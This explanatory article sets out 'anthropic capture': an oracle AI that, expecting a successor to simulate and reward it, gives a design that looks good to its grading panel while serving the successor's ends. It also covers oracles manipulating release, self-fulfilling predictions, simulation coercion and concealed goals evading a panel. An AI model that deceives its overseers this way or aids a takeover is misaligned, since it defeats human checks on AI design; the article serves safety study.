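# Anthropic capture of an oracle AI by the successor it designs

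## Oracles, episodes and the task of designing a successor

An oracle AI is one whose only intended action is to answer questions. People who worry about powerful AI agents have long discussed oracles as a safer first step, and some have suggested asking one how to build a more capable AI that can be trusted to act. Anthropic capture is one proposed way for that plan to go wrong. ("Anthropic" refers here to the philosophy of reasoning about one's own existence and position, not to the company.) The successor built from the oracle's design might later run many simulations of the moment when the oracle answered, and the prospect of those simulations might change the answer. The argument is theoretical and draws on AI safety, the study of self-locating belief and decision theory.

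### Oracles and episodes

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, in *Thinking inside the box* (2012), define an oracle as an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. They think an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but still potentially dangerous. The danger is that people act on the answers, so an oracle with goals beyond the question at hand can pursue those goals through what it tells them.

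*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017), also known as "Good and safe uses of AI Oracles", presents a deliberately pessimistic model of an oracle that is arbitrarily intelligent and maximises reward. A human asks the oracle a question, and it picks one output from a list. Most outputs end the process, but at least one, labelled *e*, eventually leads to the oracle's release, which brings the highest reward available. Any intelligent oracle therefore picks *e*. The model applies whether *e* works by persuasion, bribery or advice with a hidden side effect.

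One response is to limit the oracle's goal to a single episode, which consists of one question, its answer and the reward for that answer. An episode-limited oracle picks the answer with the highest expected reward in the current episode, ignoring rewards in any other. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this restriction crucial for their low-bandwidth oracle, which may only choose from a short list of answers believed to be safe. Without it, the oracle might give a series of answers that are each harmless alone but dangerous in combination. Armstrong later ran a competition for good questions to put to oracles. *Contest* (2019), which announced it, applies the same restriction to both of the designs it covers. Each oracle runs for a single episode and gets its reward by the end of it, and nobody asks it another question before then.

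In a post on how oracles might generalise from their training, Rubi and Johannes describe what an oracle without the limit could do. An oracle that maximises total accuracy over every prediction it will ever make does best with a rapid stream of easy questions, while one that minimises total inaccuracy does best when people stop asking. Either oracle would give up some accuracy now to steer what happens later.

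An oracle that aims only at its next reward could still be very good at reasoning about the distant future, as a commenter points out on *An AI-in-a-box success model*, a post defending confined oracles. Anyone who wants a plan or a design from an oracle needs one of this kind, and the capture argument is about such oracles.

### The counterfactual oracle

The episode limit does not prevent one kind of manipulation, because it can happen within a single episode. Suppose a widely trusted oracle predicts that a share price will rise. People buy the shares, the price rises, and the oracle is rewarded for a prediction that it made true.

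Armstrong and O'Rourke's remedy is the counterfactual oracle, which earns a reward only when its answer stays hidden from people. The questioners ask for the value of some quantity *F*, such as a company's share price in three months, and the oracle outputs a number *o*. With some small probability, an "erasure" occurs: nobody ever sees *o*, and an automated system scores it against the real value of *F* once that is known. Otherwise, the oracle shuts down immediately with a reward of zero, and people read its answer only after the shutdown.

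The reward is therefore *R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*), where *I* equals 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise. *S* is a proper scoring rule, which means its expected value is highest when *o* equals the expected value of *F*; the negative squared error, −(*F* − *o*)², is a common one. Since answers that people read earn nothing, the oracle does best by reporting the expected value of *F* given an erasure. Nobody reads *o* in an erasure, so *o* cannot influence the *F* it is scored against. The oracle no longer has a reason to choose output *e*, because escape now brings no reward.

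A small experiment in the same paper shows the effect. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a simple neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the prediction stayed hidden, each company earned a fixed amount. When the prediction was published, the company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the predicted profit. A company whose fixed amount was 6 would therefore earn 7.8 after a published prediction of 6, while a published prediction of 10.5 would have come exactly true. Training did not push the network toward 10.5, because it learned only from the hidden cases. Its error fell to zero on those cases but not on the published ones.

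Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, describes the scheme in the more familiar terms of supervised learning, with the hidden episodes as randomly selected training examples. A practical drawback is that the automated system must be able to score an answer that no person has acted on. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, someone must test the treatment in the erasure cases; otherwise the oracle is not rewarded for answering well.

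### Why ask for a successor

Bostrom gave an early version of the case for using oracles this way in a mailing-list exchange about passive AI. He wrote that a wise questioner could ask things that make the later steps safer. He also thought it might be easier to persuade people to ask a few wise questions first than to persuade them to build a friendly world-transforming AI. Competition is another reason. *An AI-in-a-box success model* raises the problem that another team could build an unsafe system shortly after the first team has its safe oracle. Owning an oracle does not stop the other team, but the oracle's answers might help. Its owners might, for example, want it to design a trustworthy agent that can act.

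When Armstrong invited suggestions for using oracles, one of the first uses proposed was alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. One entry asked a counterfactual oracle to predict the best posts on the Alignment Forum, a site for such research, over some future period. In an erasure, software would compare the predicted posts with the ones people actually wrote. Armstrong announced the prizes in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest* and said that the best suggestions for this design used it to "automate or hasten difficult human work", by having the oracle report what people would have achieved had they done the work themselves. An oracle could be asked for a successor in the same way. It would predict the design that a research team would produce, and in an erasure the team would actually produce one.

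The proposal is still current. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes plans for a "Scientist AI" that computes the probabilities of answers and has no goals of its own. Its intended uses include helping people build superintelligent AI safely. The capture argument assumes an oracle that chooses answers to get a reward, so it applies less directly to a system without goals, which a successor could not influence by offering a reward.

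Some people who favor oracles don't think they should be asked to design a successor. *An AI-in-a-box success model* gives "how can we create an aligned AGI" (an artificial general intelligence that does what people intend) as an example of a bad question. It proposes that people do the long-range planning and ask the oracle only for technical pieces that they can check quickly and that commit them to nothing irreversible. A successor meets neither condition. The questioners have to settle the reward by the end of the episode, which means estimating it, as the rules of *Contest* acknowledge. A panel would be grading the blueprint of an agent whose most important conduct was still years away.

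The oracle can give the honest design, which best serves what the questioners asked for, or a favourable design, which serves the successor's own ends at the expense of what the questioners wanted. An episode-limited oracle chooses between them by comparing the reward it expects for each, and gives no weight to the successor's later behaviour. If the panel is competent enough that honest designs tend to earn higher marks, the oracle gives the honest design.

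This is why people expected the episode limit to remove any motive to shape the future. In the discussion under *Oracle paper*, the post announcing Armstrong and O'Rourke's work, one reader objected that a patient oracle could answer every question with a message that leads to its release, and wait. The reply was that an oracle maximising an episodic reward "has no interest in the long term". The reader asked whether this just assumed that the AI would behave well. The answer was no, because the developers give the oracle its objective and can, in theory, make it episodic.

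A commenter on *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles* warned that getting an oracle to care only about the question in front of it "may be a hard problem". Rubi and Johannes find it at least plausible that many training procedures produce this short-sightedness by default, but they know of no way to guarantee it or test for it. The capture argument assumes that the developers have solved this problem and that the oracle values only the current episode's reward.

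### Knowing the world but not one's place in it

In Armstrong and O'Rourke's model, the oracle is in the only starting state, so there is no doubt about which oracle is choosing. *Embedded Agency* (2019) contrasts Alexei, who plays a video game and is outside the world he is trying to influence, with Emmy, who lives inside hers. An oracle running on a physical computer is in Emmy's position, and its world could also contain other things just like it.

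A self-locating belief is a belief about which of several indistinguishable positions or instances is one's own. For example, a passenger falls asleep on a train that will divide at a junction, with the front four coaches going to the coast and the back eight to the city. The coaches look alike and are equally full. When she wakes, she may know the whole timetable and still not know where she is heading, because she doesn't know which coach she is in. Two thirds is a sensible probability for the city, since eight of the twelve coaches go there.

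Counting becomes contentious when the number of instances is uncertain. For example, if a fair coin decides whether a computer runs a reasoning program once or nine times, and the runs are indistinguishable to the program, people disagree about what probability it should give to nine runs.

- The self-sampling assumption (SSA) is the rule to reason as if a random draw had picked you from the observers in a reference class within the actual world. (The reference class is the set of observers you count yourself among.) If that class contains only the runs of the program, either result of the coin fits what the program observes equally well, and "nine" stays at 1/2.
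- The self-indication assumption (SIA) is the rule to reason as if worlds with more instances in your situation were proportionally more probable. The world with nine runs gets nine times the weight, and "nine" rises to 9/10.

Philosophers have not settled which rule is better. Anthropic reasoning is the first of three topics in *A Stranger Priority?* (Carlsmith, 2022), a doctoral thesis on questions at the outer edge of effective altruism.

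### Newcomb's problem

The oracle also has to choose based on its beliefs, and decision theorists disagree about how to do that when other parts of the world mirror the chooser. The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box or both boxes. Yesterday, a predictor who is right 99% of the time put the million in the opaque box if and only if they predicted you would take only that box.

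Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. Your choice today can't change what the predictor did yesterday, so whatever probability *p* you give to the million being there, taking one box is worth *p* × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000 more. CDT therefore recommends taking both. This assumes that you are choosing after the predictor has filled the boxes, which is less obvious if the predictor works by simulating you.

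Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act that would be the best news, counting what it reveals about the rest of the world, including one's copies. EDT recommends taking one box, because that is strong evidence that the million is there and gives an expected $990,000, compared with $11,000 for taking both, which is strong evidence that the million is missing.

A policy-level reasoner picks the rule that it would want all its instances to follow, including whatever version of it the predictor consulted. Updateless and functional decision theory are the best-known proposals of this type. The rule "take one box" earns more on average, so the policy-level reasoner agrees with an EDT agent here. They differ if both boxes are transparent and you can see the million. An EDT agent then takes both, since its choice is no longer evidence about the contents. The policy-level reasoner still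 takes one, because if its rule were to take both, the predictor would usually have left the box empty.

Rubi and Johannes apply the distinction to oracles. A causal oracle identifies itself with only one system and treats everything it does not cause as fixed. An acausal oracle also considers what its answer indicates about its copies and its past and future selves, which Rubi and Johannes warn can undo the benefit of the episode limit. Such an oracle might give a slightly worse answer to today's question if this is good evidence that its other instances are making the same sacrifice, and if their help gains it more than it gives up. But this bargain is among instances of one oracle, each with its own reward at stake, while the successor is a different system with different aims.

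### The puzzle

The order of events seems to leave the successor no way to influence the oracle. The questioners ask for a design, the oracle gives one, the panel awards the reward and the episode ends. The successor is built only after that, when it can neither raise the reward nor take it back. It could promise to treat the oracle well or threaten to treat it badly, but the oracle gives zero weight to anything that happens after the episode.

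*An AI-in-a-box success model* discusses a similar question in a footnote. It might be easy for an oracle to simulate a past version of itself, but the author could not see how doing so would lead to any present reward, and was still confused about it. This difficulty is greater for a successor. The oracle does not care what its successor does after the episode, and the successor does not exist until the episode is over, so it is unclear how the successor could influence the oracle's choice of design.

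## What anthropic capture is and where the idea came from

The successor cannot change the real episode once it is over, but it can run copies of it and decide what happens in them. If the oracle expects many copies and cannot tell them from the original, it has reason to care about the rewards in the copies, because its own reward may be one of them. Anthropic capture means gaining influence over an agent in this way, by making it likely, from the agent's viewpoint, that it is in a simulation you control.

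Capture has three requirements.

- The agent cannot locate itself. It thinks that simulated instances of it may exist, and nothing it observes shows whether it is one of them.
- The simulator controls what happens to the simulated instances, and can make this depend on what they do.
- The agent's objective responds to what happens in the simulation. An agent that wants a high reward in its own episode meets this requirement. An agent that cares only about events outside all simulations doesn't.

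Suppose the agent can either comply with what the simulator wants or refuse. Let *p* be the probability it assigns to living in the simulation, *G* what it gains by complying if it does live there, and *L* what it loses by complying if it is real. It expects to do better by complying when *p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *L*. If *G* is 3 and *L* is 1, any *p* above 1/4 is enough. Capture fails if the agent knows it is real, because *p* is then zero. It also fails if the simulator has no control over the copies or the agent does not care what happens to them, because *G* is then zero.

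This comparison depends only on the agent's beliefs about simulators. A simulator that never comes to exist could still influence a real agent's actions if the agent thinks such a simulator is probable enough.

### From the simulation argument to Dr. Evil

The best-known reason for an agent to doubt its location is Bostrom's simulation argument, published in *The Philosophical Quarterly* in 2003. He argued that at least one of three things is true: almost all civilisations like ours die out before they can simulate people in detail, almost none of the survivors choose to simulate their ancestors, or we almost certainly live in such a simulation.

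Suppose a fraction *f* of civilisations survive and run ancestor simulations, and each of these simulates *N* histories on average. There are then *fN* simulated histories for every real one. If all histories have similar populations, the simulated share of people is *fN*/(*fN* + 1). With *f* = 1/100 and *N* = 1,000, that share is 10/11, or about 91%.

*The Misfit Prodigy*, an account of Bostrom's career, calls the simulators here humanity's "hyper-intelligent descendants". They simulate their ancestors for their own reasons and want nothing from the people inside the simulation, so nobody gains any influence.

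Elga (2004), in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, described a case in which someone is copied to make him surrender. Dr. Evil, in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, is about to destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force informs him by message that it has created a duplicate of him, called Dup, in a replica of the battlestation. Dup's experiences match Dr. Evil's at every moment, and he is reading the same message. The force will treat Dup well if he surrenders within ten minutes and torture him if he does not. Dr. Evil knows that the force never sends false or misleading messages.

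The force cannot hurt Dr. Evil himself, but Elga concludes that he should still surrender, because he should think he is as likely to be Dup as Dr. Evil, and his plans are not worth that risk of torture. Elga relies on an indifference principle, under which a person should give equal credence to two predicaments if they belong to the same possible world and are indistinguishable to the person in them.

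Elga defends the principle with a coin toss. Researchers duplicate a man called Al while he sleeps. They also toss a coin with a 10% chance of landing heads, but they duplicate him whatever the result. Al and his duplicate then wake in indistinguishable states. Elga makes three claims about the probability that Al should assign to heads when he wakes.

- It should be 10%, since waking brings no news about the coin.
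- It should still be 10% on the supposition that he is Al, since the coin has nothing to do with who he is.
- It should still be 10% on the supposition that either he is Al and the coin landed heads, or he is the duplicate and it landed tails.

The second claim makes "tails, and I am Al" nine times as probable as "heads, and I am Al". The third makes "tails, and I am the duplicate" nine times as probable as "heads, and I am Al". The two tails possibilities are therefore equally probable, and since they total 90%, each has a probability of 45%. "Heads, and I am Al" is one ninth as probable, at 5%, which leaves 5% for "heads, and I am the duplicate". Al should therefore be 50% confident that he is Al (45% + 5%).

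Elga considers only the third claim controversial. To support it, he imagines that the researchers wake only Al if the coin lands heads and only the duplicate if it lands tails. Someone would wake in exactly this state however the coin landed, so waking is no evidence about the coin. *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* (Weatherson 2005) and *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario* (Azhar, Guth and Namjoo 2021) criticise Elga's reasoning.

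The principle covers only instances within one possible world, so it doesn't determine how likely it is that any copies exist. In the story, the force is known to be perfectly honest, which settles that question. A simulator without such a reputation would first have to convince its target that the copies exist.

Elga was "not entirely comfortable" with his conclusion. Dr. Evil could have protected himself by installing hundreds of brains in vats in his battlestation, each in a state matching his own and each facing torture if it surrendered. The force could have responded with thousands of its own, and Dr. Evil with millions. Elga disliked the thought that the fate of the Earth might depend on this "brain race". In anthropic capture, several simulators can likewise compete for one agent, and the number of copies each can run affects who wins.

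### Deterring a hostile AI

Rolf Nelson applied the idea to AI in 2007, on the SL4 mailing list. He imagined two possible futures. In one, people build a friendly AI in 2040 and things go well. In the other, they accidentally release a rogue AI whose only goal is to carry out some calculation to 400 decimal places, and it is about to turn the whole Earth into computing hardware.

Nelson proposed a public promise, made in 2007. If the friendly AI arrives, the person who made the promise will ask it to create a copy of the hypothetical rogue AI, with the observations the rogue AI would have had. They will run the copy until it is about to decide whether to destroy humanity. If it attacks, they will shut it down before it finishes its calculation, and if it reforms, they will let it finish by some harmless method. A real rogue AI in 2040 would have read the whole internet, including the promise,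 and could not be sure it was not the copy.

In a second version, people ask the friendly AI which promise would have best deterred the rogue AI, and then act as though they had made that promise.

People with a friendly AI simulate an AI that never existed in their own history, to protect people in a history that went badly. This is harder than what the Philosophy Defense Force did, because the copy and the original belong to different possible worlds and Elga's principle does not cover them. The rogue AI has to estimate how likely it was that people would succeed and then keep their promise.

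Nelson gave the plan a small but not negligible chance of working. He later noted in *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007) that Elga had described a similar approach with humans. He guessed that Elga would honestly answer "No" if asked whether he would give in to such a threat.

An earlier post on Nelson's blog lists ways the deterrent could fail. The AI might destroy the world before it thought about simulations. Its programmers, sure that they were real, might give it an axiom that its world is not a simulation. Its goals might refer explicitly to things outside any simulation. An AI using something like evidential decision theory might also create many simulated copies of itself, much as Dr. Evil could have filled his battlestation with brains.

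### Bostrom's use of the term

Bostrom uses the name "anthropic capture" for the idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 13*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, lists it with confinement and tripwires as a method for controlling what an AI can do. The EA Forum entry on the term also defines it as a method of control. Both descriptions fit Bostrom's main example, in which an AI cooperates with its makers because it suspects that simulators will reward cooperation. But simulators with other aims could reward something else, so nothing in the mechanism itself favours the makers.

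Bostrom's simulators are mature civilisations, and he does not specify their motives. A young superintelligence uses a small part of one planet's resources, so simulating it takes far less computing power than simulating one that has spread across galaxies. Mature civilisations could run great numbers of these smaller simulations with a tiny fraction of their computing power.

How the AI reacts depends on its goal. Suppose an AI is 99% sure that it lives in a simulation, and it wants as many paperclips as possible. If it could make 10³⁰ paperclips in reality but only a million in a simulation, it should act as though it were in the real world, because a 1% chance of 10³⁰ paperclips is worth far more than a million. Suppose a second AI, equally sure that it is simulated, wants only 45 virtual paperclips, an example of Bostrom's. A simulator can provide all 45, so 99% of the AI's expected value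 depends on what the simulator rewards. An episode-limited oracle is like the second AI if its reward has a maximum, since a simulated episode can give the maximum too.

In a later paper, *AI creation and the cosmic host*, Bostrom discusses a "cosmic host", his term for beings powerful enough to dominate the cosmos. Humans might bring about such a host by creating superintelligences, and parts of our lives may then be taking place in the presence of a host that we have yet to build. Our position would resemble the oracle's, since the host's existence depends on what the people it affects do first.

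### An attack on an AI's beliefs

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI alignment, treated the idea as a security problem in *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, a page on the online encyclopedia Arbital. In his version, a distant superintelligence simulates many AIs that our AI cannot distinguish from itself. The most probable explanation of our AI's experiences is then that it is in one of these simulations, where the superintelligence decides what the facts are.

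Suppose people build an AI to do what its programmers really want, and leave it to work out who those programmers are from the keystrokes it receives. If it comes to believe that most instances in its position receive their keystrokes from simulated programmers, then the programmers it serves are probably simulated too, with wishes that the superintelligence chose. The superintelligence has changed what the AI's goal appears to require, without anyone offering the AI a reward.

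Yudkowsky expects the attack to succeed by default under three conditions:

1. The AI reasons about the causes of its sense data as a system inside the physical world.
2. The AI thinks it likely that distant superintelligences use logical decision theories, the family that includes policy-level reasoning, and that they care what happens in the part of the universe our AI could affect.
3. Beliefs about the environment can change what the AI's preferences tell it to do.

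The second condition is that a distant superintelligence has a motive to simulate the young AI. The simulation would take very few resources compared with the value of controlling everything the AI might later reach, but the superintelligence gains only if the AI predicts the simulations and responds. It would gain even more if the AI expected simulations that were never run. A commenter under the page argues that a good enough predictor would detect this, so the superintelligence would have to run them.

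Yudkowsky credits Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, with noticing the security problem and Nelson with an earlier, less general version. Christiano asked Yudkowsky not to name it after him and wrote that people should resolve more ordinary failures first. He also thought that an AI could learn from its errors that it was not in a simulation. An AI that was 99.999% sure it was in one might make tens of thousands of errors, but one would hope that it had learned the general lesson after the hundredth wrong prediction. The reply was that this helps only if the belief is false. If a superintelligence really is running a million copies of the AI, a procedure that removes false beliefs need not remove this one. Christiano's remedy also requires repeated wrong predictions, and an oracle that answers once gets no such feedback.

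A related page, Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences*, lists this coercion separately from blackmail, in which the AI expects a distant agent to do something terrible unless the AI obeys. The page recommends designing early AIs not to think about aliens, since no known task requires it. But an AI that designs a successor does have to think about a superintelligence, though a much less distant one.

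### Capturing a predictor

Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2023) apply the idea to language models in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. They examine a plan to get useful work from a model that only predicts. The user describes a situation, such as a research institute with several years to spend on a problem, and the model predicts the text it would produce. They list anthropic capture among the plan's major challenges. A model that treats its training data as the product of a simulation might predict that the simulation's operators will suddenly alter the simulated world. The operators could then influence the model's output almost without limit by changing what happens in their simulations.

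Hubinger and colleagues describe two routes to this. In one, the model gives a high probability to being in a simulation from the start, whatever the user describes. This could happen if a malign future superintelligence ran many simulations of the model to influence it. This is the closest case in this history to a successor simulating the oracle that designed it.

On the other route, the user's own description makes the model suspect that it is in a simulation. Suppose the model initially assigns a 1% probability to being in a simulation, and the user tells it that a random number generator has produced an output with a one-in-a-thousand chance. If a simulator would always arrange that output, the weights are 0.01 for a simulation and 0.99 × 0.001, or about 0.001, for reality, so the probability of a simulation rises to about 91%. The calculation is also relevant to counterfactual oracles,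 because an erasure is an unlikely random event and the only one in which they earn a reward.

Careful wording of the request won't solve the problem, because anything the user describes could also happen in a simulation. Whether simulations affect the model's answers depends largely on what it has learned to predict. It might understand its data as coming from particular physical sources, such as certain cameras or websites, and predict what those sources will show next. Simulated sources elsewhere would then be irrelevant. Or it might treat its data as a stream that any process could have produced, including a simulation.

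Hubinger and colleagues hope that a model might never represent the simulation hypothesis, since training does not require it. But a model that learned a very general search over explanations would come across it anyway. A model might instead consider the hypothesis and refuse on principle to be blackmailed, but they think such a model would have to be more like an agent, which the plan was meant to avoid. They conclude that confidence on this point will probably require tools for inspecting what a model has learned.

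### Paying a hostile AI to spare people

In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi (2024) returns to Nelson's hope of using simulations to protect humanity. He proposes that if people succeed in building an aligned superintelligence and spread through the universe, they should spend a small part of their resources simulating societies that are about to build advanced AI. When a hostile AI takes over one of these societies, the simulators watch what it does. If it leaves the humans unharmed and commits to letting them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years, the simulators give it ten planets in the real universe. Otherwise, they give it at most a server to run on.

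The AI must commit itself before it becomes much more intelligent, because later it might be able to find out whether it is in a simulation. If it turns out not to be in one, it can conquer everything else, but the commitment still protects Earth.

An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible loses one planet by sparing Earth if it is in the real world, and gains ten if it is in a simulation. By the inequality given earlier, it should spare Earth if it assigns a probability above 1/11, about 9%, to being in such a simulation. Matolcsi offers the AI real planets outside the simulation. This is important because Bostrom's paperclip maximiser could achieve so little inside a simulation that it ignored the simulation hypothesis.

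Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute takes the opposing view in the post *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*. According to Matolcsi, several of Soares's arguments are against other schemes, such as convincing an AI that humans at today's level of technology are simulating it, or getting half the universe from it in exchange for less than half. Soares accepts that some of his copies are in simulations, but sees no particular reason to expect those simulations to reward an AI in outer reality for being nice to humans. Matolcsi replies that humanity's descendants are among those most likely to simulate this period, and that some of them will want to give such rewards.

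In the comments on his post, Soares made three objections to a proposal that Matolcsi considers equivalent to his own. One is that humanity may fail in nearly every version of history. Someone who gives humanity a 20% chance may only be unsure about an outcome that is already nearly settled, and in that case humanity does not succeed in 20% of the quantum branches of the world. If success requires 75 coincidences, each with even odds, the branches where it happens have a combined weight of about one in 4 × 10²². Even if the survivors gave up everything they had, they could then hardly buy a single star for humanity in the branches where it failed. Running more simulations would not help, because the survivors would have to compensate each simulated AI separately. Matolcsi doubts that the odds are so bad, and thinks that the count could start from the world of 200 years ago, when more outcomes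 were still possible.

Soares also objected that the survivors would not know which of many possible hostile AIs to give resources to, since one might want paperclips and another might want giant gold obelisks. Matolcsi thinks this doesn't apply to simulations, where the simulators can watch the AI that emerges. The remaining objection was that the survivors might prefer to use their resources on themselves. Matolcsi answers that he and others would give the AI resources from their own share.

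The argument about odds seems the strongest of these, but it depends on the AI wanting something that takes a lot of resources to provide. A simulator can give an episode-limited oracle everything it wants with almost no resources, by setting a number inside the simulation. The oracle must still consider the simulation likely enough to act on.

### How capture differs from similar kinds of influence

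In acausal trade, agents that never interact each do something for the other, because each has worked out that the other will do its part. This does not require simulation. *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (Bostrom, 2014) proposes building an AI that wants every region of the universe to contain a "cookie", an object that takes few resources to make, such as a particular one-megabyte file. Distant AIs could build cookies in their own regions and gain some influence over our AI in return.

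If this AI gets proof that it is real, capture ends because *p* is now zero, but the trade can go ahead because the AI still wants cookies in places it can't reach. Some schemes combine capture and trade. Matolcsi thinks his proposal is basically an acausal trade. A policy-level paperclip maximiser might spare Earth even if it knew it was real, because the same rule would earn planets for its simulated copies, but a causal one would not. An episode-limited oracle with the same proof has no use for cookies or planets elsewhere, since neither adds to its reward.

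A simulator could also try to influence an agent by rewarding the original system later. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* mentions that a confined AI might malfunction in whatever way made people most likely to switch it on again. Similarly, a successor might promise to restart the oracle after the episode and give it an enormous reward. That could influence an oracle with long-term goals, even one that knew it was not simulated, but not an episode-limited oracle. Under anthropic capture, the simulator gives the reward within the simulated episode, so an oracle in that episode would receive it as its current reward.

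An oracle can earn its reward through a self-fulfilling prediction. For example, a trusted oracle's forecast of a higher share price can push the real price up. This requires neither copies of the oracle nor doubt about its location. A captured oracle might give the same forecast because it expects a simulator to score that answer as correct, whatever the real price turns out to be. Rewarding the oracle only in an erasure removes the self-fulfilling motive, but doesn't by itself remove the simulator's influence, because a simulator can fake an erasure too.

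## The argument that a successor could capture its designer

The successor that an oracle designs could be the simulator in anthropic capture. It would re-run the episode in which the oracle designed it, and the prospect of those re-runs could change the design. The argument has eight steps.

1. More than one design would satisfy the panel that marks the oracle's answer.
2. Some of these designs would produce a successor able to re-run the episode many times.
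3. That successor would reward the favourable design in the re-runs and give the honest design little or nothing.
4. The oracle foresees this when it answers.
5. Nothing the oracle observes tells it whether it is in the real episode or in a re-run.
6. It therefore gives real weight to being in a simulation.
7. It values reward in a simulated episode as much as reward in the real one.
8. So it gives the favourable design.

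The eight-step argument is a reconstruction from several sources, and no published work seems to set out all the steps together. The nearest is a note in *Fitness-Seekers*, an article by the AI safety group Redwood Research on systems that pursue reward or something close to it. The note credits Carlsmith with the "speculative possibility" that a short-sighted AI might believe a future AI has taken over and is simulating it to give it a reason to work toward the takeover. In that version, the earlier AI does not design the later one. Steps 5 to 7 follow Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's general accounts of anthropic capture, and step 3 resembles two scenarios by Armstrong in which future AIs reward oracles for helping to create them.

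Steps 1 to 4 are about the panel, the design and the successor's motives, and the later steps have their own conditions. Step 5 requires the successor to reproduce the episode closely enough to fool the oracle. Step 6 depends on how the oracle counts its possible instances, and step 7 depends on exactly what it values. Even if the first seven steps hold, an oracle that counts only the causal effects of its answer might not take the eighth.

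### An example with numbers

As an illustration, suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. In the real episode, the panel would give 0.90 to the honest design and 0.85 to the favourable one. If people build the favourable design, the successor later runs *N* = 1,000 simulated episodes, in each of which the favourable design earns 1 and the honest design earns 0.

| Where the oracle is | Honest design | Favourable design |
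|---|---|---|
| Real episode | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Simulated episode | 0 | 1 |

An oracle that chooses the favourable design loses 0.05 if it is in the real episode and gains 1 if it is in a simulated one. By the inequality given earlier, it does better with that design when *p*, its probability of being in a simulation, is above 1/21, or about 4.8%. At *p* = 1%, the honest design is worth 0.891 and the favourable one about 0.852. At *p* = 10%, the honest design is worth 0.81 and the favourable one 0.865.

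The number of simulations does not appear in this comparison and matters only because it may affect *p*. The successor can't improve its offer by raising the reward above 1, so the main thing it can vary is how many episodes it runs.

A stricter panel makes capture harder. If the favourable design would earn only 0.40 in the real episode, *p* must be above 1/3 for the oracle to choose it. If the design would earn nothing, the threshold rises to about 47%, so an oracle that was 90% sure it was in a simulation would still choose it.

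But people are unlikely to build a design that their panel has marked at zero. Without the successor there are no simulations, and an oracle that can work this out has no reason to expect any. Step 1 therefore matters mainly because the panel's verdict determines whether the successor will ever exist. The favourable design has to be good enough for people to build it.

### What the panel can check

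In *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AIs might fake good behaviour in training to gain power later, Carlsmith discusses which tasks people can check. If they ask an AI to hack into a computer and make a blue banana appear on its screen, they can see whether the banana is there. An AI that wants only reward in the episode then has no reason to do the job badly. It may be harder to tell good alignment research from research that only looks good. Carlsmith isn't sure how serious this problem is, because much useful research might consist of fairly simple experiments with clear results.

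He also compares two ways an AI could produce bad research. It could optimise the research to look as good as possible, like software written to impress a manager who can't program, or to help a takeover, like software written to embezzle money from the company without the manager noticing. A weak supervisor might miss either problem, but the second is much more dangerous.

Carlsmith expects an AI that seeks only reward in the episode to produce mainly the first kind of work, provided any takeover would come after the episode. For example, if no takeover is possible for at least six months, an AI with a shorter episode has no incentive to support one. It would report another AI's takeover plans if doing so earned it more reward. Anthropic capture would be an exception. The oracle would still care only about reward in its episode, but it would produce the second kind of work because it expected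 a simulator to reward it for doing so.

Carlsmith also argues that an AI that optimises only for reward will probably get more of it than one that also tries to support a takeover, because the second AI has to make compromises. The 0.05 gap in the example is consistent with this, since the favourable design has to both please the panel and serve the successor's ends. If the panel could see no difference between the designs, the gap would be zero, and any nonzero probability of being in a simulation would be enough to make the oracle choose the favourable design.

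### Why the successor would run the simulations

The successor can simulate the oracle only after people have built the successor. By then the oracle has already given its answer, and nothing that happens in a simulation can change it. Simulations also take computing power that the successor could use for something else. A successor that considers only the effects of its actions, and places no value on the simulations themselves, would not run any. An oracle that foresaw this would not expect to be in one.

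Simulators often have a more obvious motive than the successor does. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* analyses a game in which a human principal puts an AI through *N* simulated tests before giving it the real task. The principal restricts the AI's memory, so the AI is unsure whether, or how often, it has played before. In each test and in the real task, the AI has the same choice between the principal's favourite action and its own. The tests are worth running because the principal can use the results to decide whether to deploy the AI. The successor lacks this reason, since it runs its simulations after the oracle has decided and already knows what the oracle chose.

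The simulations look even more pointless if the copies are exact. The successor exists because the oracle gave the favourable design. If the oracle always gives the same answer in the same situation, all 1,000 copies will also give the favourable design and earn 1, so the successor never has to apply the penalty. If the oracle gives the honest design, people build a different successor, and this one never runs the simulations. The zero in the table can influence the oracle only through its belief about what an honest answer would earn in a simulation.

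The penalty would sometimes apply if the oracle chose partly at random. Suppose the oracle gives the favourable design 30% of the time, so the successor has a 30% chance of existing. If the successor exists and repeats the episode 1,000 times with new random numbers, about 700 of the oracle's copies will give the honest design and earn nothing.

The successor might follow through because its design includes the goal of re-running the episode and rewarding the favourable answer, just as some people want to repay a favour even when nobody would know if they didn't. It would not need to gain anything else from the simulations. It would also have a reason to keep the goal when it modified itself, since dropping it would mean fewer of the simulations it wanted.

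This goal might be hard for the panel to notice. Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, suggests that even a superintelligent system could have a lasting weakness in how it makes decisions. Developers could introduce this "Achilles heel", as he defines it, through design or training, and it would cause failures in unusual situations but have little effect on ordinary performance. A goal of running simulations could be just as inconspicuous, though it wouldn't be a weakness from the successor's point of view. It might have no visible effect until the successor had a lot of spare computing power that nobody could stop it from using. Casper presents his idea as a hypothesis, so it supports only the possibility of such a hidden goal.

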